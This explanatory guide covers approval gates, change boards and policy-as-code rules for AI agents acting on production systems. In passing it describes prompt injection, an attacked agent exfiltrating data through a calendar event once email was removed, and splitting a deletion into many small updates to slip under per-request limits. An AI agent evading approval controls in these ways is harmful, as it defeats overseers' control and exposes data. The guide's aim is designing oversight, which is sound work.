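# Named approvers, change advisory boards and architecture review boards as gates for AI agent actions in production

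## The approval gate and the two boards

An approval gate blocks an action until an authorised person approves it. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands or change records. Organisations that run agents can put approval gates in front of production, the live systems that customers or staff depend on. Much of what an agent does, such as reading a log file, needs no gate. The gate is for restricted actions, which policy allows only after human approval. The named approver who approves or refuses these actions is an identified individual, not a team or a shared account, and their decision is recorded.

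Two kinds of committee that predate AI agents could also make these decisions. A change advisory board (CAB) assesses, schedules or approves changes to live IT services. An architecture review board (ARB) judges whether a system's design meets the organisation's technical and risk standards. An organisation that has both must work out what each should decide once agents start requesting changes at any hour.

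### How an agent changes a live system

The AI model inside an agent produces text and cannot access a database by itself. When a task calls for an action, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool with whatever credentials the organisation has supplied, and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. A long task can take dozens of these rounds. The approval gate goes between the request and the run, where the software can wait for approval before it runs the tool.

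When a coding agent proposes a change to a program, by contrast, a human colleague either merges it into the shared code or sends it back. Merged code then goes through a pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and deploys it to production. *Change Enablement in the Cloud* (2024), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends pipelines in which no change deploys automatically until the workflow has completed every required step, including creating a change record. AWS also advises customers to keep changes small and reversible, and to automate the reversal of failed ones where they can. A bad proposal therefore has to get past a human reader and a series of tests, and any damage it then does may be reversible.

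An agent with a production credential can skip all of this by sending a command directly to the live system, which may run it within seconds. A live command is also harder to review than code waiting for a merge, because its effect depends on the state of the system when it runs.

It is easy to misjudge whether an agent is proposing changes or acting on production, though. The test is whether a person decides anything between the agent's output and the live system. AWS describes certified pipelines that deploy on demand because the automation enforces the approvals. An agent allowed to merge its own code into such a pipeline is acting on production, even if everyone calls it a coding assistant.

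The company that built the model is badly placed to make that decision. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that a provider may know a model's failure modes best and still not know a customer's contracts, internal approval chain or exposure to a specific act. Wang concludes that the organisation that bears an action's consequences should have final authority over it. Providers would keep strong authority over the release of dangerous models, since they can often see those dangers first. The paper comes from a company, Ond Holdings, favours a control architecture from Wang's own field of agent governance, and compares policy documents without measuring how any gate performs. Its point about local knowledge still holds, because no model provider knows which of a shop's monthly reports depend on which columns of its database.

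### An invented example: the column in the orders table

In a hypothetical example, an online shop keeps its orders in a production database table of 80 million rows. An engineer asks an AI agent to remove anything no longer used from the database. The agent searches the shop's application code, finds nothing that reads or writes a column named `old_voucher_code`, and asks to drop it with a one-line command, which would delete the column and all its values. But the agent searched only the application code, so a finance report or an export to a partner could still depend on the column.

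### The change advisory board

Change advisory boards come from IT service management, the discipline of running IT as a service to its users. The best-known guidance in this field is ITIL, originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library, which the British government's Central Computer Telecommunications Agency developed in the 1980s. One early volume was *Change Management (IT Infrastructure Library)* (1989).

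CERN's *Glossary*, a list of ITIL version 3 terms hosted by the European physics laboratory, defines a change broadly as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect services. The definition doesn't depend on who or what makes the change, so the invented agent's column drop qualifies. In the same glossary, the change advisory board only advises a change manager on assessing, prioritising and scheduling changes. Its members usually come from the IT provider, the business and outside suppliers.

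Many boards approve changes as well as advise on them. The glossary of the University of Houston's *IT Change Management Committee (CMC)* describes a board that meets weekly and approves changes of medium to high priority, risk or impact. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* reproduces guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, in which change advisory boards "review and approve proposed changes".

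ITIL 4, released in 2019, renamed change management "change enablement" and, according to AWS, recognises automation and decentralised approval. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* policy similarly gives the decision on an individually assessed change to a designated "change authority", and the board may offer expert advice when the impact is high. The DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) research programme, which surveys software teams, questions whether approval by outside boards reduces failures at all.

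ITIL Version 5 has not overturned this. Jouravlev and Griffith call it an evolution of ITIL 4 in *ITIL Foundation (Version 5), what's new?*, written for PeopleCert, which owns ITIL. According to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, the detailed practice guides did not change at launch, and updates are planned for the second half of 2026.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL sorts changes into three types, and the type determines how much approval each one needs.

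A standard change is a routine change approved in advance. CERN's examples are a password reset and standard equipment for a new employee. Metro State's *Change Management*, an older university policy, lists the criteria: a defined trigger; tasks that are well known, documented and proven; authority given in advance; and usually low risk.

An emergency change is an urgent change that follows a shortened path, for instance to end a major incident or install a security patch. Someone still has to approve it, and at Reed College a separate emergency board does so.

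A normal change is one that people assess individually. IT Process Maps' *Change Management* defines it as any change that is neither standard nor emergency. The invented column drop is a normal change because nothing is broken and the shop has no proven procedure for deleting data from a table of that size.

Under an AWS rule of thumb, a resource that deploys automatically, without a human trigger, should not need a change ticket. This could mislead anyone who applies these types to agents, because an agent also takes many steps that no human triggers one by one. The rule is meant for groups of servers that grow and shrink with demand. Every new server starts from the same image, a stored template, and the image and the group's settings stay under change control. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody has checked the equivalent of the image. The rule's focus on whatever does the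 deploying still applies to agents, where it means their configuration and permissions.

Segregation of duties, the rule that whoever makes or requests a change may not approve it, applies alongside the three types. According to the DORA research programme, the reason for the rule is that no individual should control the process from end to end. The Aerospace Corporation's *CM-3(4)* gives a spaceflight example in which one engineer proposes a patch to flight software and another official, often from mission assurance, must sign off on its security impact before anyone packages it for upload. Agents make the rule easier to break by accident. In the invented shop, the request carries the agent's name, but the engineer launched the agent and set its goal. If the same engineer approved the drop, one person would have controlled the whole change, even though the log would show two parties.

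### The architecture review board

Architecture review boards, by contrast, come from enterprise architecture, the practice of planning how an organisation's systems, data and business processes fit together and should develop. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes TOGAF, a widely used framework for this practice. An older TOGAF chapter, *Architecture Board*, describes a group of executives who review and maintain the overall architecture and save money by preventing one-off solutions and unconstrained developments. The chapter recommends four or five permanent members and no more than ten. Such a board can also grant a dispensation, which is permission to depart from the agreed architecture for a fixed time and a defined set of services.

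Here too, organisations differ over how much the board decides. The Open Group's more recent guide, *Architecture Governance*, describes a common failure in which the board believes it holds the decision rights over the architecture, when those rights belong to the stakeholders. The board's role is to check the process: whether the architect involved the right stakeholders, whether subject experts agree with the facts, and whether the stakeholders understand how uncertain the plan is. In the University of Ottawa's *Architecture Review Board*, by contrast, the board approves reference models, policies and standards, as well as exceptions to the university's architecture strategy.

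The title of a change advisory board or an architecture review board is a poor guide to its powers. An organisation that wants either board to have a say over AI agents has to write down whether the board advises or approves and, if it only advises, who decides.

### One action, a class of changes, an agent's powers

The simplest way to divide the work is by what each party approves.

| Who decides | What they decide on | In the invented shop |
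|---|---|---|
| Named approver | One action | Whether the agent may drop this column now |
| Change advisory board | A class of changes, or an exceptional change | Whether column drops on large tables can ever become standard changes |
| Architecture review board | The agent's design and powers | Whether the agent may hold a credential that can alter production tables at all |

Neither ITIL nor TOGAF designed this division for agents, but parts of it already exist. Reed College's board, for example, pre-approves monthly security patching once, as a class, and does not review individual patches. An exceptional change is one that no class covers and no single approver can judge. Moving the invented shop's whole orders table to another database in the week before its biggest sale would be exceptional, because it affects several teams and involves a business risk as well as a technical one.

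Mixing up the levels causes problems in each direction. If every restricted action went to a board that meets weekly, a request arriving at a random time would wait three and a half days on average before anyone discussed it, and the facts behind it might have changed. If the named approver were the only control, an approver who thinks the agent should never be able to drop columns could refuse this request, but the agent would keep its credential and might send a similar request tomorrow. Approving the design doesn't settle individual requests either, because an architecture review board can reasonably let an agent propose and carry out column drops without having any view on `old_voucher_code`.

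### The steps of the gate

For a single restricted action, the gate works through eight steps in order.

1. **Classify:** the gate's software compares the request with the organisation's policy to determine whether the action may run, must wait for approval or is forbidden.
2. **Record the policy decision:** the software stores a policy decision record, the account of which rule, in which version and on which facts, allowed, held or refused the action.
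3. **Assemble evidence:** the agent and other tools fill the evidence pack, the material that the approver sees before deciding and that the organisation keeps afterwards for audit.
4. **Check rollback:** the gate confirms that the action has a rollback path, the tested steps, with their time and owner, that return the system to an acceptable state.
5. **Approve:** the named approver reads the evidence pack and approves or refuses this one action.
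6. **Execute:** the gate releases the action exactly as the approver saw it.
7. **Verify:** someone other than the agent, or an independent automated check, compares the live system with the result that the request promised.
8. **Close:** the person responsible for the change records the outcome and, if the action failed, starts a review.

Most of this is ordinary change control. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces a NIST security control under which an organisation determines which types of change it controls, reviews and approves or disapproves each proposal, documents the decision, implements what it approved, keeps the records and monitors the activity. At VCU Technology Services, the IT department of a US university, a change is complete only when the requester has validated and documented whether it worked. The change manager then closes it or arranges a review of the failure. Step 7 departs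 from that practice because an agent should not make the final judgement on whether its own change worked.

Wang describes a comparable sequence for agents, with five checkpoints: admissibility before the action, opening the action, capturing assumptions, approval, and closing the outcome. Capturing assumptions is a useful addition to the older lists. The invented agent assumes that nobody uses a column if the code never mentions it, and an approver can challenge that assumption only if it appears in the evidence pack.

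The biggest change with agents is the pace. Software can finish the first two steps in moments and often the next two soon after, so requests pile up at the one step that needs a person's attention. Reviewers also miss some bad actions, so the gate checks the rollback path before approval and the live system after it.

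## Deciding which agent actions need approval

The gate first compares a request with the organisation's policy, so someone has to decide in advance how to handle each kind of action. Four outcomes cover most cases. An automatic action runs at once. A notify action also runs at once, and the software notifies a person. An approve action is a restricted action, so it waits for the named approver. A forbidden action never runs, even if someone would approve it.

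The most important distinction is between notifying someone and requiring their approval, because an approver can prevent damage that someone who is only notified can only repair. Notification therefore suits actions that people can easily undo. It is a poor compromise for an irreversible action that the organisation would rather not delay.

### What to sort by

Reversibility is the best place to start, but it is easy to overestimate because many undo commands don't restore everything. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The earlier state must exist in full, in a version history or a copy made beforehand. Whoever acts must already have the authority to write that state back without help. No one outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can contain the whole earlier state without giving anyone the means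 to restore it.

Blast radius, meaning how many systems, records or users an action could harm, often depends more on a command's inputs than on the tool. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program run. Changing the number can be routine, but setting it to zero switches the program off. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agent actions on a seven-level scale that treats reach separately from reversibility. An action that reaches another party ranks above a permanent loss that affects only the current user, and granting someone access ranks higher still. That order is debatable, since losing a database can do more harm than giving someone access by mistake.

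Owiredu-Ashley also found a good reason not to sort actions by tool name. In one test, a defence removed the email tool to stop an agent under attack from sending data to the attacker. The agent instead added the attacker's address to a calendar event, and the benchmark counted the run as a successful defence.

Data sensitivity matters because restoring a backup cannot undo a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their highest class, even if the sender can delete the message later. Reading is usually harmless in itself, but an agent that has read customers' addresses can leak them in a later step.

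Environment is the easiest factor to apply. In the invented shop, an agent could drop `old_voucher_code` from a test copy without approval, because anyone can make a new copy. Running the same command against production would need approval.

### Why the model's confidence does not count

All of these factors describe what an action does, unlike the model's stated confidence. Dropping a column destroys the same values whether the agent reports 60% or 99% confidence that nobody needs them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* warns that a model can hallucinate harmful actions "with complete confidence". Attackers can also plant instructions in the material an agent reads (prompt injection). If high confidence lowered an action's class, an attacker would only need to make the model report high confidence. Even without an attack, confidence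 can mislead when it rests on an incomplete search, as the invented agent's did.

An agent's doubt is more useful than its confidence. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a controller that sets how strict its checks are by each action's declared reversibility. With the same level of doubt, it may let a reversible action continue under monitoring but send an irreversible one to a person. An agent's doubt can therefore reasonably raise an action's class, but its confidence should never lower it.

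The policy should also consider the source of an instruction, because software can record it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a policy with stricter rules for instructions found in retrieved content, such as a web page, than for instructions from the agent's user. When an instruction comes from retrieved content, the policy blocks all irreversible actions and requires a person to approve even reads, because the policy engine cannot determine whether someone planted the text.

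### How published schemes sort the same action

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides agent actions into three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, notifies the operator when it takes medium-risk actions, and needs explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. No tier is for forbidden actions, but AWS recommends an automated filter that removes policy violations before they reach a reviewer.

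*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an order of evaluation in which deny rules come first and override everything else, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest.

Podala Narasimha's scheme is for Kubernetes, software that runs and manages programs across many servers, and it sorts by environment as well as by action:

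| Type of action | Development | Staging (final testing) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, then a person reviews it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notify | Approve |
| Delete | Approve | Approve | Forbidden |

Waghmare and Sufi sort by how far someone can undo the action:

| Class | Meaning | Default treatment |
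|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on outside state | Act |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable: a further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover, including changes to access or availability | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act without explicit authorisation |

All four schemes would normally let an agent read a server log, but they differ on restarting a production service. Under AWS's tiers, an organisation could rate a restart as medium risk and require only a notice. Podala Narasimha requires approval, and Waghmare and Sufi would too if they counted the restart as a change to availability. A notice is reasonable for a single restart, since a mistaken one often does little harm. It is much less reasonable for repeated restarts. Podala Narasimha describes an agent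 that makes an incident worse by repeatedly restarting a program whose real problem is a failed database. Requiring a notice for the first restart and approval after a few repeats would deal with both cases.

The schemes disagree further on the hypothetical column drop. AWS would require approval because the loss is irreversible. Huang and Zhou would send it to a person unless the organization had written a rule denying it. Podala Narasimha's table would forbid it as a production deletion. Waghmare and Sufi would start it at R4, but a confirmed copy of the old values could lower it to R1, where the agent acts first and tells someone afterwards.

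The disagreement is partly about the process a deletion should go through. When Podala Narasimha's rule blocks a deletion, the agent gets a message to open a pull request (a proposed code change) instead, so a person still decides before the pipeline runs. This is better for an organisation whose pipeline already handles database changes.

The R1 route is harder to defend here. If the partner's export ran after the column was dropped but before it was restored, an outsider would already have acted on the changed data, so restoring a perfect copy of the column would not be enough. The invented shop has no pipeline for large column drops and doesn't know who reads the column, so it puts production column drops in the approve class.

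### Writing the classification as code

Policy as code means writing such decisions as rules that software can apply, and keeping them under version control like other code. A policy engine applies the rules outside the agent, so nothing the model writes can change them. Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine of this kind, with a rule language called Rego. The invented shop's rule could look like this:

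```rego
package shop.agents

default decision := "forbid"

# METADATA
# id: DB-7
decision := "hold" if {
    input.environment == "production"
    input.operation == "drop_column"
    input.data_class in {"public", "internal"}
}
```

The gate sends the facts about a request to the engine as `input`. If all three conditions in rule DB-7 are true, the decision is `hold`, and the request waits for approval. If any condition is false or a fact is missing, the rule produces no result and the default, `forbid`, applies. The rule has no row limit because dropping a column destroys its values whatever the table's size.

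The last condition lists the kinds of data that the shop accepts, because a rule that only excluded payment data would let through a column that nobody had labelled. Waghmare and Sufi likewise recommend that any rule that lowers a class match a narrow, known form, since the absence of a dangerous word is weak evidence that a command is safe. For example, a database command that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

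In Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, each request specifies who is acting, the action, the resource and the context. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine tests every policy against the request. It returns Allow if at least one `permit` policy matches and no `forbid` policy does. Otherwise, including when no policy matches, it returns Deny.

Cedar can only answer "allow" or "deny", so the software around it has to handle cases that need a person's approval. *OpenKedge* (2026) annotates certain Cedar rules and escalates to a person when one of those rules applies. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose a separate policy layer, influenced by Cedar, whose decisions can carry obligations such as human approval. Rego rules can return any value, so a rule can return `hold` directly when an action needs approval.

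Cedar also skips any policy that produces an error. Its designers chose this so that one broken policy could not block every request. In an approval gate, however, a `forbid` rule that fails because a fact is missing has no effect, so a broad `permit` rule may let the action through. Cedar returns these errors with its decision, so the gate can hold any request that produces one.

Any engine also depends on facts that the agent could get wrong or an attacker could influence. In an AWS example, a discount rule checks a customer's tier and an order quantity. The tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the model's own request. In the invented shop, the gate should parse the command to identify the operation, take the environment from the database connection, and look up the data class in the shop's data catalogue, rather than accept the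 agent's description of any of them.

Changes to the rules also need review, because their effect is easy to misread. In another AWS example, a shop refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then adds a condition so that the refusal applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. A tool that compares Cedar policies can report that the new version is more permissive.

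Some policies can't be translated into coded rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) converts a synthetic policy for a clinical agent, with 56 points in eight sections, into the policy language Cedar. Four of the eight sections produced no Cedar rules, because applying them means judging the content of text. Similarly, a team can write "hold every column drop" as code, but not "don't delete anything the business might miss". Deletions under the second policy go to a person, who can judge what the business might miss.

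### The policy decision record

For the invented column drop, the policy decision record would contain:

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Decision identifier | `dec-58213` |
| Policy version | `shop.agents`, revision 34 |
| Input facts | Agent: `db-cleanup`; launched by: the engineer's user name; command: `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN old_voucher_code`; operation: `drop_column`; environment: `production`; rows: 80 million; data class: `internal` |
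| Rule matched | `DB-7` |
| Result | `hold` |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists fields for all six items, but rule identifiers generally appear only if policy writers assigned them, as in the comment above DB-7. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives two uses for these identifiers. An auditor can ask why a decision was made, and a policy's author can trace a disputed decision to the clause responsible. Cedar returns a list of the policies that determined its decision, which is empty when it denies a request because no policy matched.

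*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, includes a useful field showing that the check came before the action and controlled whether it ran. Without that field, a log entry written after the fact could look much like a real gate decision.

### Could an auditor replay the decision?

An auditor can test the invented record by loading revision 34 of the policy, supplying the stored facts and comparing the result with the recorded one. The environment is production, the operation is a column drop and `internal` is on the list of accepted data classes, so the engine returns `hold` again. This test works only if the engine always returns the same result for the same facts and policy version. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires this property of policy evaluation, and AWS claims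 it for Cedar.

The replay can still fail, for example if someone has deleted revision 34. Open Policy Agent can also erase sensitive inputs before it uploads a log. If it erased the data class, DB-7 would no longer match and the replay would return `forbid`. The log lists the erased fields, so the auditor could still see the cause.

A decision may also be hard to replay if the policy queried the data catalogue during evaluation, because the catalogue might return a different result a year later. Open Policy Agent can store the original results for replay, but it drops them when the log entry would be too large to upload. It is safer for the gate to do the lookup first and pass the result to the policy as an input.

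Whole records can also go missing. Open Policy Agent lets administrators filter out chosen decisions, and it discards entries above a rate limit if they set one. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies the policy and version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who supplies them, and the rule for deciding the answer. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this standard. "Every production column drop the agent requested in October met revision 34" can meet it, but if a required record is lost, the right verdict may be "undecidable". Administrators should therefore exempt decisions about restricted actions from both the filters and the rate limit.

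*Brain API* (2026) compares its own decision record with a conventional log of admitted and rejected requests on six questions that an auditor might ask. The decision record contained answers to all six, and the log contained answers to two on average. The test favours Brain API because two of the questions are about alternatives that a conventional checker never receives. An auditor can confirm Brain API's choice without the policies or the original inputs, but must trust the record about which options passed policy. To check whether the engine applied the rule correctly, the auditor still needs the policy version and the facts.

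Even a perfect replay doesn't show that the facts were true. If the catalogue wrongly labelled a payment column as `internal`, the engine would return `hold` every time, and only someone who looked at the data would find the mistake.

### Where classification goes wrong

If the classes of action are too coarse, people are asked to approve too many actions or too few. Waghmare and Sufi applied several policies to 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. A policy that only separated reads from writes would have paused 1,895 times across 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. A looser policy that asked only about high-severity actions would have paused 1,087 times. But the researchers could link 29 attacks to a specific action, and the looser policy would have stopped 9 of those actions, while the read/write policy would have stopped 18. All the recordings came from one model.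 No person approved or refused anything, so the figures measure how often each policy would pause a run and how many attack actions it would stop, but not how much harm it would prevent.

The labels supplied with tools are also coarse. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard in which a tool can be labelled read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their five classes and compared the results with their own draft labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference changed whether the action needed approval. The draft labels may be wrong in some of those cases, but the hints cannot express "compensable", so an organisation shouldn't use them as its only classification.

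Classes can also be too fine. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sets out twelve, from reading data to creating other agents. It separates drafting something for a person from recommending a decision, although both are fully reversible. The distinction is unnecessary if an approval gate treats both the same way. Huang and Zhou warn that an overly fine scheme becomes a maintenance burden.

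People can disagree about ratings even with only five classes. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft labels, only 75 of 148 ratings matched, and 67 were higher. Sufi is a coauthor and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had suggested, so this doesn't measure how often independent reviewers would agree, but it suggests that the boundaries between classes need worked examples. A new class is worth adding when it changes the outcome, the approver or the evidence required. If approvers accept every request in a class, that class may be a candidate for a standard change.

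Individually harmless steps can add up to a restricted change. Suppose the invented shop lets agents update up to 1,000 rows without approval. An agent could then empty `old_voucher_code` through 80,000 separate updates, each within the limit, and the data would be lost just as if the agent had dropped the column.

A rule that checks one request at a time cannot catch this. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes policies that also use the session's history, for example to cap an agent's total financial exposure. The invented shop could count the rows changed in each column and hold further updates once the total passed a limit. The count would have to persist across restarts. It would also have to include other agents' changes, because *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* warns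 that several agents together can have capabilities that none has alone.

Counting is also more reliable than asking another model to spot the pattern. Owiredu-Ashley had three leading models grade recorded attacks, including some where an agent sent data out and then deleted the original. All three graded each of these chains by its worst single action and missed the escalation, which a simple program had identified from the same records.

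However, how well history rules work depends on what they count as dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi tested one that asks for approval when an agent has read data and then uses a tool that could send it outside. It covered all 29 linked attack actions, 11 more than the read/write policy, with only nine extra pauses in the harmless runs. It covered those 11 because it treated fetching a web page as a possible way for data to leave. When the researchers treated fetches as ordinary reads, coverage fell to 18.

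Finally, some actions will fit no class, because tools change faster than policies, and a default determines what happens to them. The Cedar rules in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* allow everything that no specific rule forbids, which would leave every new tool in production uncontrolled until someone noticed it. Huang and Zhou send unmatched actions to a person. That is safer, but the approver gets a request that nobody has thought about, perhaps with no agreed evidence to read. AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, blocks unmatched actions.

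Blocking is the better default for production, even though it will sometimes stop useful work. The invented shop's policy blocks by default through its first rule, and each refusal leaves a policy decision record with no rule matched. The policy's maintainer can review those records regularly and classify the actions that agents need.

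## Choosing the named approver

Rule DB-7 holds the invented column drop until someone approves it, so the shop has to choose an approver. If it names one person in advance, that person knows that checking the change is their job, and an investigator can go to them later with questions. Posting the request in a team channel for whoever is free would be quicker, but each member could assume that a colleague had checked the change, and afterwards nobody might be able to explain why it had looked safe.

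Shared accounts hide which person acted. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which sets detailed IT security rules for financial firms in the EU, permits them only as an exception. The firm must still be able to hold someone accountable for actions taken through them, because malicious users could otherwise hinder an investigation.

A team can still supply the approvers. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that blocks a merge until a set number of people from designated teams have approved changes to particular files. The named approver is then whichever team member approves the change.

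### What the approver needs

An approver needs authority over the affected system, not just seniority elsewhere in the organisation, because they accept a risk on behalf of everyone who depends on that system. They don't need a credential that can change it, and without one they can't skip the gate and run the command by hand. A NIST control reproduced by Open Security Architecture requires organisations to limit the privilege of changing production and to re-evaluate it periodically.

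The competence an approver needs depends on the action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that approvers have the domain expertise to evaluate what an agent does. Its example is people who have an agent write a whole program but lack the engineering knowledge to review the code. In the hypothetical example of dropping a database column, the approver has to understand the command and also know which systems outside the application read the table.

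The approver also needs time, which organisations rarely set aside. If a proper check takes 15 minutes and the shop's agents make 20 requests a day, checking them takes five hours a day. Someone with another full-time job will not do it properly, even before approval fatigue sets in.

Finally, a refusal has to stop the action without disadvantaging the approver. A junior engineer whose manager launched the agent may not feel able to press the refuse button. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that organisations could require a written justification before the person either approves or rejects. Asking for both is important because, if only refusals need an explanation, approving becomes the easy way to clear the queue.

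IMDA notes that it may be more productive for a person to edit an agent's plan than to accept or reject it whole. The approver in the invented example might want the agent to rename the column first and wait a month to see whether anything breaks. Renaming the column is a different action, so the gate should treat it as a new request.

### Comparing the candidates

The owner of the affected system is usually the best choice. Wang warns of "authority without consequence", where whoever decides doesn't have to live with the result. Wang is writing about AI providers, but the point also applies inside an organisation. An owner who would have to restore deleted data has a good reason to read the request carefully. Owners have their own biases, however, and one who has promised to cut storage costs may be too willing to approve deletions. Some owners are business managers who can't read the command,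 in which case a technical deputy should decide.

An on-call engineer is the natural approver for emergency changes, such as restarting a failed service at night, because they are awake and dealing with urgent faults during their shift. However, they may know little about the system, and the standard a request has to meet changes with the weekly rota, so they are a poor choice to approve a deletion that could wait until morning.

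A senior engineer will probably spot more technical mistakes than anyone else on this list. But seniority doesn't bring authority over another team's data, and an experienced programmer may not know what the finance department does at the end of the month. If requesters can pick their own senior engineer, they will also soon learn who approves fastest. The gate should select the approver based on which system is affected.

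Risk officers are independent of engineering deadlines and used to refusing requests. But they usually can't tell whether a database column is in use, so they would have to rely on the engineer's or the agent's account. They are more useful for deciding which classes of action need approval than for judging a single command.

Two-person approval requires agreement from two people other than the requester. NIST's version, dual authorisation, covers both approving a change and carrying it out. According to a copy of the NIST text in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, both people must have the skills to tell whether the proposed change correctly implements the approved one, and both are accountable. Organisations should consider rotating the duty so that the same pair can't collude indefinitely. The control is optional and appears in none of NIST's standard baselines, according to the table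 of requirements on myctrl.tools.

A second approver takes as much time as the first and may add less than expected, because each can rely on the other to have looked properly. The two should therefore have different expertise. For example, two database specialists reviewing a deletion of payment records would both tend to overlook a finance report that uses those records, which a finance manager could catch.

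In the invented shop, the named approver for the column drop is the database owner, the employee responsible for the orders database. The owner has authority over the table, understands the command and would have to organise the recovery. The owner may not know about the finance report, so the shop also asks the finance team whether it uses the column. Finance can object, but the owner decides. The European Commission's regulation similarly requires IT projects to draw on information and expertise from the business areas they affect.

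### When an agent acts for an employee

The launching engineer's approval probably doesn't satisfy segregation of duties, even though the agent wrote the command and the engineer only reviews it.

The argument fails because the engineer can make the same mistake as the agent. An engineer who believes that the application code shows every use of a column will find a search of that code convincing, and will approve the action based on the same false assumption.

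Self-approval fails more badly against misconduct. An engineer who wanted to destroy voucher records to hide a fraud could ask the agent to tidy up the table and then approve its request. The agent might object, but nobody should rely on that, since its instructions came from the person the approval rule is meant to restrain. The person who launched an agent should therefore not approve its restricted actions in production.

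An independent approver will be slower and have less context than the launching engineer, who knows best what the change is for. That is a good reason for the engineer to check the request first and withdraw it if it is wrong, but not a good reason to count the engineer's check as the approval.

Outside production, the person who instructs an agent can often approve its actions too. IMDA's framework describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, it asks its user before it edits a file or runs a command, and an approval to edit lasts only for that session. These prompts protect developers from surprises in their own projects, but they don't provide segregation of duties, because the user gives both the instructions and the permission. The framework's guidance on human oversight doesn't require the approver to be someone other than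 the user, so an organisation that wants this rule has to add it.

It isn't always obvious who launched an agent. If an agent runs on a schedule, the responsible person is whoever scheduled it and set its goal. If one agent starts another, the gate should trace the chain of launches back to a person. Someone who takes over a run halfway through and gives the agent a new goal also becomes a requester.

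Reviewers can become requesters without noticing. If the database owner, while reviewing a change, tells the agent to drop two more columns, the owner has requested a change and someone else should approve it. A reviewer who only asks for a safer version of the same change can still approve it. If such requests disqualified reviewers, they would soon stop making useful suggestions.

None of this works unless the software can identify who launched the agent. *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery*, a practitioner's handbook, points out that a version control system may record a developer as the author of a change without recording that the developer delegated the work. When an agent has its own account, the log may instead contain only the agent's name. The gate should record both the agent and the person who launched it, take that person's identity from their login, and reject any approval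 from them. The invented policy decision record already has a "launched by" field that the gate can compare with the approver's identity.

### GitHub's rule for its own coding agent

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can write a change and open a pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* currently states that if a repository requires approvals, your approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it before anyone can merge it. An earlier version of GitHub's documentation, from May 2026, makes clear that this rule applies to the person who asked Copilot for the pull request.

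The rule used to be stricter. In July 2025, when the agent was still in preview, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* stated that people who had assigned an issue to Copilot could not approve the resulting pull request. Now they can approve it, but their approval doesn't count. This keeps the independent check and records their opinion, which is useful if the change later causes problems.

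The rule applies only where a repository requires approvals, so elsewhere it does not stop the person who launched Copilot from merging its work. It also may not cover everyone who shaped the change. Anyone with write access can direct Copilot through comments on the pull request, but GitHub documents the restriction only for the person who requested the pull request. An organisation that also wants to exclude people who directed Copilot through comments needs its own check.

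Copilot can also review code, and GitHub treats its reviews as comments by default. Since 1 September 2026, however, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths.

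The announcement makes no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. In a repository that requires one approval, an engineer might ask Copilot for a change, get Copilot's approval and merge the result. An organisation should test whether GitHub blocks this before turning the feature on. Approval by software is an automated check, so an action that needs nothing more should be classed as automatic, whatever its label in the log. The invented shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages. It should keep the folder of database changes off the list and use the required reviewer rule to ensure that the database team approves those changes.

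### What laws and standards require

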